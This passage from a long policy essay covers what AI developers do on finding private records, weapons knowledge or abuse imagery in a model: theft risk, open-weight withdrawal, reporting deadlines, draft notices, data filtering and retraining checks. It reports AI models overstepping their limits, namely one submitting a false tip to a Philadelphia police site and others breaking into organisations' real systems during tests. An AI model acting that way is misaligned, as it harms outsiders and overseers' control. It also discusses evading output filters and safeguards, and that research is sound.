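| Filter removes 99%, chance of theft halved | 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.035% |

At that point, halving the chance of theft does more good than making the filter ten times better. Retraining also can't undo a theft, because it replaces the model only on the developer's servers and the thief can keep using the old one.

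In 2024 researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the machines that run the model. The developer can start by deleting copies it doesn't need, once lawyers confirm that no legal hold covers them. It should require two people to approve any copying of the weights, and keep the decryption keys in hardware that doesn't release them.

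The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model in under five hours. At 10 megabits a second, copying would take about 18 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. The service could still run, because 10 million answers a day of 2,000 characters each need only about two megabits a second on average. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need between four and five days, so somebody has to check the traffic every day. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

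A thief probably wouldn't steal the model in Case A to get Hale's record. But if the thief published the weights, anyone could search them for the record without a filter blocking them. Hale would then be in the same position as someone whose data is in an open-weight model.

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, because it doesn't control the copies people have downloaded. The best-known example began with LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion image addresses and captions that developers used to collect training images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 3,200 entries pointed to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, took it down and released a new version in August 2024 with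 2,236 links removed.

Cleaning the list didn't change models already trained on it, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on it that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face, a major site for sharing models, in late August 2024, about eight months after the report. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models that it no longer actively maintained. Other people still had the files, and a copy soon appeared on the same site.

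A developer that has released a model's weights can delist the model, notify users, change the licence and publish a replacement. Delisting is the fastest of these steps, but it mainly stops casual downloads. The host can find exact copies by their hashes, but not versions that someone has fine-tuned or compressed. Notices reach only the users that the developer or host can identify.

A new licence may not bind people who accepted the old one. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave users "perpetual" and "irrevocable" permission to copy the model, though it also required them to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. A developer can cite such a clause when it asks companies to switch, but the clause is unlikely to affect an anonymous user.

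People will switch to a replacement model only if it does what they want. Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out in late 2022, before Thiel's report, and its developers had filtered sexual images out of its training data. Many users stayed with version 1.5, partly because they thought the new model was worse at drawing people. A developer that wants people to stop using a contaminated model should therefore make the replacement better at ordinary tasks as well as cleaner.

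These measures are worth taking because fewer people will use a model that is hard to find and out of date, but they can't protect Hale or the children in the images as well as withdrawing a hosted model would. If the model in Case C turns out to be open-weight, the developer should delist it the same day, while its lawyers work out what the developer may still legally keep. In Case B, the developer should cancel any plan to publish the weights, because publication can't be reversed.

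### Whether restriction gains much if others catch up

Critics argue that restricting one model achieves little when comparable open-weight models soon appear. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with what he takes to be the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's view that governments and companies can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. Safeguards on downloaded models won't prevent this misuse either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

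In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed models on computer security, about the same as the 210 days in Case B. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

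The gap between closed and open-weight models is measured from the day a closed model comes out, not from the day its developer discovers a problem, so a 210-day restriction may give the developer less than 210 days of protection. If the model in Case B had already been out for 60 days when testers found the weapons knowledge, open-weight models would catch up 60 days earlier in the interim period than if testers had found it at release.

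| Age of the model when the problem is found | Days of lead left if open models are 4 months behind | Days of lead left if they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| New | 122 of 210 | All 210 |
| 60 days | 62 of 210 | 153 of 210 |
| 150 days | None | 63 of 210 |

These figures hold only if the model was among the best available when it came out. They measure the gap in computer security or general ability, which may differ from the gap in biology. SaferAI's evaluation put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both fields, so the developer in Case B shouldn't count on a longer lead.

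The objection doesn't apply to the other two cases. A better open-weight model doesn't make Hale's record public unless its developer trained on the same page, and it doesn't make serving a model that contains illegal images lawful.

In Case B, a delay of a few months is useful if people use it to strengthen defenses. The Mythos partners used theirs to fix software flaws, where speed matters. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies can often release a fix within days, but developing a vaccine or getting DNA suppliers to screen orders takes much longer, so the same delay probably helps less against biological weapons.

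Restricting a model also puts defenders at a greater disadvantage as open-weight models improve. As long as no other model has the dangerous ability, withholding the restricted model from everyone keeps that ability from attackers. Once an open-weight model can do the same, attackers can use it freely, while researchers who rely on the hosted service still get refusals. This is a strong argument for giving vetted researchers early access, even though each approval adds some risk of misuse or a stolen password.

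Developers shouldn't conclude too quickly that other companies' models have made their own restrictions pointless. If every company cites the others' models as a reason to relax, standards fall everywhere, even though nobody chose that outcome. An open-weight model that matches the restricted one on a test may also be harder to use. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, while anyone with an account can ask a hosted model a question.

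The developer in Case B can check each month whether to keep the restrictions by having the same specialists put the same questions to the best open-weight model. If that model gives them clearly less help than the developer's own, the restrictions should stay. If it gives them as much, the developer should first approve more researchers and defenders. It should loosen the limits for the general public only if the specialists also find that an ordinary user could easily get the same help from the open-weight model.

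## Telling authorities, affected people, customers and the public

Users notice when a model stops answering questions about a person or a whole field, and some will guess why. The developer should explain what has happened before they guess, and give each audience enough information to act on. But the weakness may last until retraining, which is 210 days away in Cases A and B, and a careless notice can help attackers find it.

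### Deadlines for telling authorities

Most reporting laws deal with incidents, such as a theft or an injury. A dangerous ability that testers discover in a model usually isn't an incident by itself.

| Rule | Deadline | Does the find trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR breach rules | Regulator within 72 hours; affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high | Probably in Case A, not in Case B |
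| EU AI Act and its code of practice | First report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Possibly in Case A; in Case B only after serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Not from a test result alone |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 | Not from a test result alone |
| US law on child abuse images | As soon as reasonably possible | Case C, though the duty is less certain for training files |

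Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, even by accident. The developer in Case A should report the incident, although it could argue that this wasn't a breach because nobody broke into anything and the model only repeated what it had learned. Strangers received a health record from a service that should have protected it. If the developer stays silent and loses that argument, it will have missed the reporting deadline, whereas an unnecessary report only means filling in a form and perhaps answering some questions.

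The 72 hours start when the developer is reasonably certain that personal data has leaked, which in Case A means when staff reproduce the leak or find it in the logs. The developer can send further details later. Under the GDPR, a company doesn't have to tell the people affected if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. A filter doesn't meet that test here, because strangers have already read some of the leaked data.

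The Digital Omnibus may change these rules. The European Commission proposed requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches, and within 96 hours. The member states want each country to have its own entry point for reports instead of a single European one, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Neither change is law yet.

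The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Signatories to the code of practice have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the weights, and ten for a death. They have 15 days for other serious harm, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the 15-day deadline might apply to Case A.

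Case B isn't a serious incident as long as nobody has come to harm. But under the code, developers should still update the risk report they gave the AI Office if a finding undermines it, as weapons knowledge that earlier tests missed would. They should also check their compliance deadlines, because Cornelißen notes that changes postponing some of the AI Act's dates have been in force since July 2026.

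SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The specialists' results in Case B fit none of these definitions, and New York's amended act uses similar ones. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that has published a reassuring assessment of the model should correct it.

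In Case C, the US duty to report to NCMEC may not cover training files, but the developer should report them anyway, since NCMEC accepts voluntary reports. The developer shouldn't try to identify or contact the children shown, because the authorities are better placed to do that safely.

The legal duty to report is therefore least clear for the most dangerous of the three finds. The developer in Case B should still tell the AI Office and a government institute that tests AI models, because they can warn other developers and check whether the interim controls work.

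### Telling the person affected

Martin Hale needs to know what the developer has changed. It may have removed his record from the training data, from the model or only from the model's answers, and "we have dealt with your request" could mean any of these. CNIL recommends that the developer tell people whether it took their request to be about the training data or the model, and how it responded. This matters most when the developer has corrected the training data but not yet the model.

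CNIL says that if Hale asks for a copy of his data, the developer should give him the results of its investigation in a form he can understand, with examples of answers that contained his data. The ICO adds that he can ask which organisations received the data. If the developer refuses any part of his request, it must explain why and tell him he can complain to the regulator or go to court.

Suppose Hale complained on March 2, the day staff confirmed the leak. The developer could write to him that week:

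> Dear Mr. Hale, you wrote to us on March 2. We have confirmed that our AI model memorised a record about your health and showed it to other people. We are sorry. We found about 300 answers containing the record in our logs for the past 30 days, and we no longer have older logs. We have blocked answers about you in all our products, which makes another leak much less likely, but we can't rule one out. We have taken the record out of the data we use for training, but it is still in the model. We plan to replace the model by September 28, and we will write to you when we have done so, or on that date if we are late. We have kept one locked copy of the record as evidence, along with a copy of the model and the answers we found. We will ask whether you need the record for a claim before we delete it. People who saw the record may have kept it or passed it on. You can call Ana Ruiz on [number]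 to see examples of the answers or to find out which companies have received the model. You can also complain to [regulator] or go to court.

The letter covers the answers, the training data and the model in separate paragraphs because the developer has done something different about each. It doesn't name the illness, in case somebody else opens the letter. It also leaves out the questions that prompted the model to output the record. Hale can get those questions from Ruiz after she has checked his identity.

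Company lawyers may want to remove the sentence about another leak. It should stay, because a filter that blocks 99% of leaks would still let about 21 through before retraining, and the sentence may lead Hale to warn his family or employer. The letter also commits the developer to writing to Hale on September 28 even if the new model is late, so he doesn't have to ask for an update.

### Telling companies that use the model

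Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that erases, corrects or restricts personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL suggests logging who downloads a dataset, so the developer knows whom to tell, and requiring those recipients by contract to pass corrections on. Once the retrained model is ready, the developer should also encourage companies with earlier versions to delete or replace them.

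A single partner can undo much of the filter's benefit. Suppose a partner handles 5% of the traffic in Case A on its own servers and never installs the filter. Those servers would leak the record every two days on average, or 105 times in 210 days. The other 95% of the service, with a filter that blocks 99% of leaks, would leak it about 20 times.

The notice to these companies should therefore contain the affected model versions, the filter and its settings, a test that shows whether the filter works, and a date by which the company must switch it on. The developer should ask for written confirmation and, if it can, cut off companies that don't reply. It should later tell them when the replacement model will be available and when the old one will stop working.

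If the developer runs the filter on its own servers, customers only need to know that some answers about private individuals may disappear. A partner that has to run the filter itself needs Hale's name, which the developer should send separately to one security contact. Some customers will have their own duty to report a breach, and if the developer processes data on their behalf, it must tell them about the breach without undue delay.

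### How a notice can help attackers

A public notice that named Hale would probably hurt him. If the publicity raised the number of requests about him from 100 a day to 10,000, the model would reveal the record in about 1,000 answers, and a filter that blocks 99% of those answers would let ten through each day, as many as before the developer installed it.

Computer security researchers have long handled this problem through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after users can get a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet that deadline, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out, so that people have time to install it.

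A simple model helps explain why the fix matters. Suppose a notice multiplies the number of attacks by k, and people who read it prevent a share d of the harm those attacks would do. The notice then reduces total harm if

$$k(1-d) < 1$$

The figures below are invented.

| Notice | Attacks multiplied by | Harm prevented | Harm compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, fix available | 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
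| Same flaw, no fix | 5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Case B, general warning | 1.2 | 25% | 0.9 |
| Case B, with working prompts | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |

The general warning in Case B is only narrowly justified. If it multiplied attacks by 1.4 instead of 1.2, it would do slightly more harm than saying nothing. The case for writing to Hale doesn't depend on this calculation, because the letter attracts no attackers and he has a right to know.

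The usual 90-day deadline for publishing details would expire 120 days before the model is retrained. The filter is a partial fix. On a hosted model, it protects every user at once without anyone installing anything, unlike a software patch. But it can fail, and published details would help people defeat it. In Case B, the details might never become safe to publish, because the new model may have the same knowledge and the same prompts may work on other companies' models.

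Dropping the deadline without replacing it would be a mistake. Security researchers adopted deadlines because some software makers left flaws unfixed for as long as the public didn't know about them, and a developer waiting for a convenient training run has the same temptation. In Case B, a better substitute is for the developer to give a regulator or government testing institute the full details at the start, and for that body to decide at fixed dates whether the public should learn more.

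The developer can also announce that a problem exists without describing it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has published the name of the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries publicly on December 2, before the companies did.

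The two companies don't name the affected algorithms in their joint statement, and they are withholding their methods. They do tell people to move to the newer US standards for quantum-resistant encryption, which rest on different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule, with critical systems finishing sooner.

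Not revealing which algorithms are weak harms defenders relatively little here, because the advice is the same whichever ones they are. Hale can't protect himself unless he knows the leak concerns him. In Case B, the public has no equivalent of a new encryption standard to switch to. But companies that make DNA to order can check suspicious orders more carefully, and they may need more detail than the public gets.

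The vagueness still caused confusion. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US government issued two notices on December 2. In one, three federal bodies including the National Security Agency (NSA) found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two notices. The companies' statement also left unclear whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures was affected. A developer that withholds details should at least agree with the authorities on one description of the severity before anyone publishes.

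The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. They may have a security reason, but without the dates outsiders can't check their claim to have reported the weaknesses "promptly". Publishing the dates on which a developer found a problem and told the authorities usually wouldn't help an attacker.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

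According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) adds that the police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

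Detection took 72 days and notification another nine, so reporting within a day of the discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only about a tenth. To tell people sooner, a developer mainly has to find problems earlier, for example by regularly searching its logs for actions that affected outsiders. But the nine days are harder to excuse, because the police could have checked their records within hours of a phone call.

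Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases. The company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police still made their own public statement. A developer should expect the people it notifies to speak publicly, and shouldn't write anything to them that it would be embarrassed to see published.

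A fast notice can also be incomplete. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems. It disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts with a method chosen partly for speed, and had missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

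Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and published the fourth incident on September 9. Publishing the first three early was still the right choice, since waiting for the complete search would have delayed the notice by about six weeks. But staff who publish early should state what they have and haven't searched, so that readers don't mistake the first count for the final one.

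### The case for openness and the case for delay

The best argument for openness is that a developer that stays silent avoids bad publicity, keeps its customers and faces less pressure to retrain, while other people bear the risk. Secrecy may also fail, as OpenAI found when users worked out much of its list of blocked names. Outside review can also expose mistakes. Anthropic came across its fourth incident because it was preparing material for an outside evaluator.

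The best argument for delay is that nobody can take back a published detail. A developer can publish more later, but a working prompt may help attackers until the model is retrained, and perhaps for years if it is an open-weight model. Early findings are also often wrong. If a developer announced after one alarming test that its model had weapons knowledge, it might have to withdraw the claim, and people would take its next warning less seriously.

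Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This supports looking for weaknesses early and telling defenders about them. It also weakens the case for long secrecy, because adversaries may find what the companies withhold.

Most arguments for openness concern the existence of the problem, its dates and the developer's response, while the danger comes mainly from topics, prompts and test answers. The developer can therefore disclose the problem, its dates and the response early while withholding the more dangerous details. Delay is much harder to defend when the developer wants to hide that anything happened.

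| When | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 3 | Tell the regulator and any partner that runs the model | Tell the authorities in full and partners enough to block the field |
| First week | Write to Hale | Tell users that biology answers are limited during a safety check |
| Once the block passes outside tests | Publish the general rule on health data, without the complaint | Publish the notice below |
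| Every month | Write to Hale if anything changes | Publish an update; the authorities review what stays secret |
| After the retrained model passes its tests | Tell Hale and the partners, and publish the number of leaks without his name | Publish how well the controls worked, but not the prompts |

In Case C the developer should warn other organisations that use the same dataset. If it can't identify them all, it may have to name the dataset publicly. It should never publish the addresses of the images or the search terms that lead to them.

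### A public notice for Case B

Suppose testers find the weapons knowledge on March 2 and the block passes its first outside tests on March 11. The developer could publish this the same day:

> On March 2 our testers found that our model can help with some work on biological weapons. Since then we have withheld most biology answers from general users in all our products. We told [authority] on March 3. Outside specialists have tested the block and will keep trying to get around it. We searched 30 days of conversations and found no sign that anyone had used the model for this purpose, but the search may have missed something, and we have no older logs. We aren't publishing the topics, the prompts or the model's answers, because they could help someone misuse this model or another one. [Authority] has all of them and will review each month whether we should publish more. If the block affects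 your teaching or research, you can apply for access at [address]. We ask anyone who finds a way around it to tell us privately at [address]. Our next update will be on April 11.

The notice names biology because users have already seen those answers disappear, so hiding the field would protect very little. It doesn't name an organism or a stage of the work because those details could save an attacker weeks of searching. The phrase "can help with some work" is deliberately vague about how much the model helps, because a precise figure would mean little to most readers and could advertise the model to the few who want that help.

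The notice gives the period and limits of the search, because "we have no evidence of misuse" would be true even if nobody had looked. It leaves out a retraining date because readers would assume the danger ends on that date, which retraining can't guarantee in Case B.

Staff should monitor the private address for reports from the first day, because someone who finds a way round the block and gets no reply may post it publicly. The developer should answer each report within a day and agree with the finder on a date for publishing whatever is safe to publish. It should also share the technical details privately with other leading developers, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because their models have probably learned from much of the same science.

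## Retraining, checking removal and ending the interim controls

The developer in Case A has promised Martin Hale a new model by September 28. Keeping his record out of that model depends on work that starts months earlier, when engineers who may not know about his complaint assemble the training data.

### Carrying the find into the next run

The developer needs a removal list, a standing record of everything that must stay out of future training data. For Hale, the entry holds the source addresses, keyed hashes of overlapping runs of words from his record, the date, the reason and the name of someone who can answer questions about it. Case B has no text to hash, so its entry describes the field that the data filter must cover. The entry for Case C holds image hashes.

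CNIL suggests adapting the "rejection lists" that already exist for some other kinds of processing, so that a developer never collects the data of people who have objected. Excluding a record at collection takes the least effort, but it works only for addresses the developer already knows. The developer should therefore apply the list again to the assembled corpus and to the data for every later stage of training.

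Exact copies are easy to find by address and hash. Staff can then search for shared runs of words to find copies with a new headline or a missing sentence. Paraphrases are harder to find, but software can convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and rank the passages by how close they are to the record. Doing this for trillions of tokens is expensive and produces many false matches, so staff should start with passages that mention Hale, his town or his employer, and read the closest ones.

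The old model can also put the content back into the training data. Developers often use existing models to write training examples or tidy up web pages, and a model that has memorised Hale's diagnosis may write it into either. The content can also return through users' conversations if the developer trains on them, because the logs already contain about 300 leaked answers. Web pages where people have posted the model's answers can reintroduce it too. The developer should record which model produced each generated document, keep the affected model from being used to write about people, and run the removal-list search over generated text as well as collected text.

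Hazardous knowledge is harder to catch this way. But training on a suppressed model's output isn't always harmful. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites an experiment in which a new model, trained from scratch to imitate an unlearned one, performed like a model trained only on harmless data. The models in that experiment had at most 500 million weights, so it is weak evidence that the old model in Case B can safely write biology training material for its successor.

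Finally, the new run must start from a point before the content entered training. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that even models retrained without the unwanted data could recover high accuracy on it, because they retained what an earlier pretraining stage had encoded. If Hale's record entered during pretraining, the developer has to repeat pretraining.

### What data filtering achieves

To remove a capability, the developer has to filter a whole subject out of the training data. In the most thorough public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained on ordinary data and others on data without dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses).

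The filter had two stages. Software first flagged any text containing at least two terms drawn from a set of 24,453 biology documents, and a small classifier then decided whether to drop it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged text, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did, and filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips. At that rate, the same chips would filter a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in about six weeks, so filtering alone doesn't explain a 210-day wait.

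The researchers tested the models on WMDP, a question set used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. They first discarded questions that other models could answer without reading them, because picking the longest answer scored 46% on the full set. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

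The filtered models were also much harder to tamper with. When the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, for up to 10,000 steps, the models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text without biology soon undid those added safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This matters for any developer that lets customers fine-tune its models, and even more for one that publishes weights.

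But the filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An extra safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of such material prevented this, though no defence withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. A developer in Case B that filters its training data and then connects the model to web search therefore leaves it able to use hazardous material it finds online. O'Brien and colleagues see a use for this ability in hosted models, where a provider could connect a database of sensitive biology for vetted users only.

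Dropping whole documents also discards harmless text, because a news article may contain a single dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tried to remove medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. Token filtering left the largest model about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions and was slightly worse at biology. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as many tokens of further training as restoring that of a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

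Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion weights. This is encouraging, but all these models are tiny by commercial standards, and none could figure out how to make a weapon from a chemistry course. The tests show that filtering keeps a small model from learning a subject, but a large model might still work out part of it from the remaining data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns that it is costly, makes errors and can reduce data quality.

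### The Kimi K3.1 Pro comparison

The best evidence from a large commercial model is less encouraging. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion weights. During development, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning that followed, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

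Its test asked models to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security data left in | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
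| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the security data lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. The rest remained, presumably because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing the program. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which would slow some attackers, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

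The comparison doesn't test full retraining, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3. The cuts therefore didn't affect what K3 had learned in pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data too might have done more.

Moonshot didn't want an open model to extend what AI can do in hacking, and it defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need such models to check old code. Maier calls this a serious argument but points out that 81% is high for a model anyone can download. Both points are fair, but a developer in the position of Case B has published a threshold, and a model that exceeds it is unacceptable even if a rival's model is more dangerous.

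Moonshot trained a version without the cuts and reported both scores, and every developer in Case B should do the same. Making the comparison before the main run is better still. Two small models, one trained with the filter and one without, would show whether the filter affects knowledge of the subject at all, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a full run. Small models may fail the specialists' questions either way, so the developer should compare how well they predict text in the field.

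### Why one record is easier to remove than a capability

Hale's record exists in a limited number of copies, and the search can miss a few of them and still succeed. If the corpus contains 40 copies and the search finds 38, the remaining two will probably leave no usable trace in the model, because models memorise a text much less when it appears only a few times in a very large corpus. Nothing else in the training data would lead a model to Hale's diagnosis unless other pages discuss his health.

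A model learns a capability from many different documents. Roland and colleagues simulated a filter that misses a lot by labelling only half of their training data and leaving the unlabelled dangerous material in. The resulting model predicted text in the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model would have after 85% of its training. Removing only half of the virology papers therefore barely reduced the capability, whereas removing half of the copies of a rare record might halve the problem or end it.

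Memorised text also seems to sit in a smaller part of the model. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), setting a tiny share of a 1-billion-weight model's weights to zero stopped it from continuing memorised passages and hardly changed its predictions on other text. The experiment measured only the model's output, so the passages may still have been stored in the model. Nobody has found a comparably small set of weights that holds "biology useful for weapons".

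Successful removal is also easier to define for a record than for a capability. The new model should respond to Hale's record as it would to an invented patient's. A capability has no such benchmark, so someone has to judge how much help from the model is too much.

### Confining knowledge to separable parts

Some researchers are trying to build models in which a developer could switch off a dangerous subject on the day of the find. In Roland and colleagues' design, each layer of the network has one large core block and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

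$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where h is the signal passing through the layer, E₁ is the core block, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

Training creates the separation. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process it, but the training step always changes the module and changes the core only half the time. When the model trains on ordinary text, the step changes the core, and one time in five the training process also switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the virology module, which the developer can leave out when serving the model.

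In an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, switching modules off gave nearly the same result as filtering the data. Further training restored the missing subjects less easily than after unlearning. The design also coped much better than filtering with missing labels. When half the data was unlabelled, the unwanted subjects were still at 60% of their full-training level, compared with 85% for filtering. The researchers suspect that once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology papers also mostly change that module.

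Roland and colleagues estimate a fivefold saving in training cost, because filtering would need a separate run for each of their five combinations of subjects. A developer that wants only one version, without virology, would not get this saving. During an interim period, the method is useful because it is fast. The developer in Case B could have switched the module off on day 0 for everyone except vetted laboratories, and perhaps avoided waiting 210 days.

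*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar method that removed biology learned from Wikipedia with less damage to other knowledge than filtering caused, though it took some extra computing. Neither method helps with a subject that nobody thought to separate before training. Roland and colleagues add that dangerous and useful knowledge may overlap too much to separate, and that they haven't tested whether the separation survives fine-tuning into a finished product. A module that is only switched off is still in the model file, so anyone who steals the file gets the module too. The developer can claim removal only after deleting the module from the served copies.

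Related designs handle single records. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) steers repeated text into reserved units of the network, but every copy needs the same label during training, and the method worked poorly when half the labels were inconsistent. A paraphrase of Hale's record would probably get a different label. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) keeps information about individual pictures outside an image model's weights, so the developer can delete a picture by its key. *Designing to Forget* (2026) has the model use its training data directly for each prediction, so deleting an item from that data is enough. These designs would replace a 210-day wait with something like an ordinary database deletion, but the developer has to choose them before training, and nobody has shown that they work for a large language model.

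### Checking the new model

Staff should repeat the original tests on the new model with the same prompts, settings and number of tries. If the legal hold allows, they should also run these tests on the sealed copy of the old model for comparison. The output filters should be off for both models. Staff should also add new prompts, in case somebody has tuned the new model to refuse the old ones.

For Case A, a convincing result might look like this (the figures are invented):

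| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 3,000 varied questions about Hale | 300 | 0 |
| Rank of his record among 99 invented ones, by probability | 1st of 100 | 46th of 100 |
| Further training needed to teach the record | A tenth of that for an invented record | The same as for an invented record |

The last test is needed because the model's answers alone can't show that the record is gone. This test teaches the record to a copy of the new model, so staff should run it on a locked machine and destroy the copy afterwards. In the second test, a clean model should rank the record near the middle, and a last-place rank would suggest suppression.

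If the new model fails the removal check, the developer should look for copies of the content that the search missed and keep the interim controls running. It shouldn't release the model with the old filter and treat the problem as solved.

The developer also needs to test the new model for every earlier entry on the removal list and for hazards the old model didn't have. K3.1 Pro, for example, was far better at hacking than K3 even after the cuts. Some filters need rebuilding too, because a probe that reads the old model's internal activity won't work on new weights, where the same idea produces different activity. In Case B the developer has to train and test a new probe before the switch, or the new model will go into service with less protection than the old one.

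### Moving users and retiring the old model

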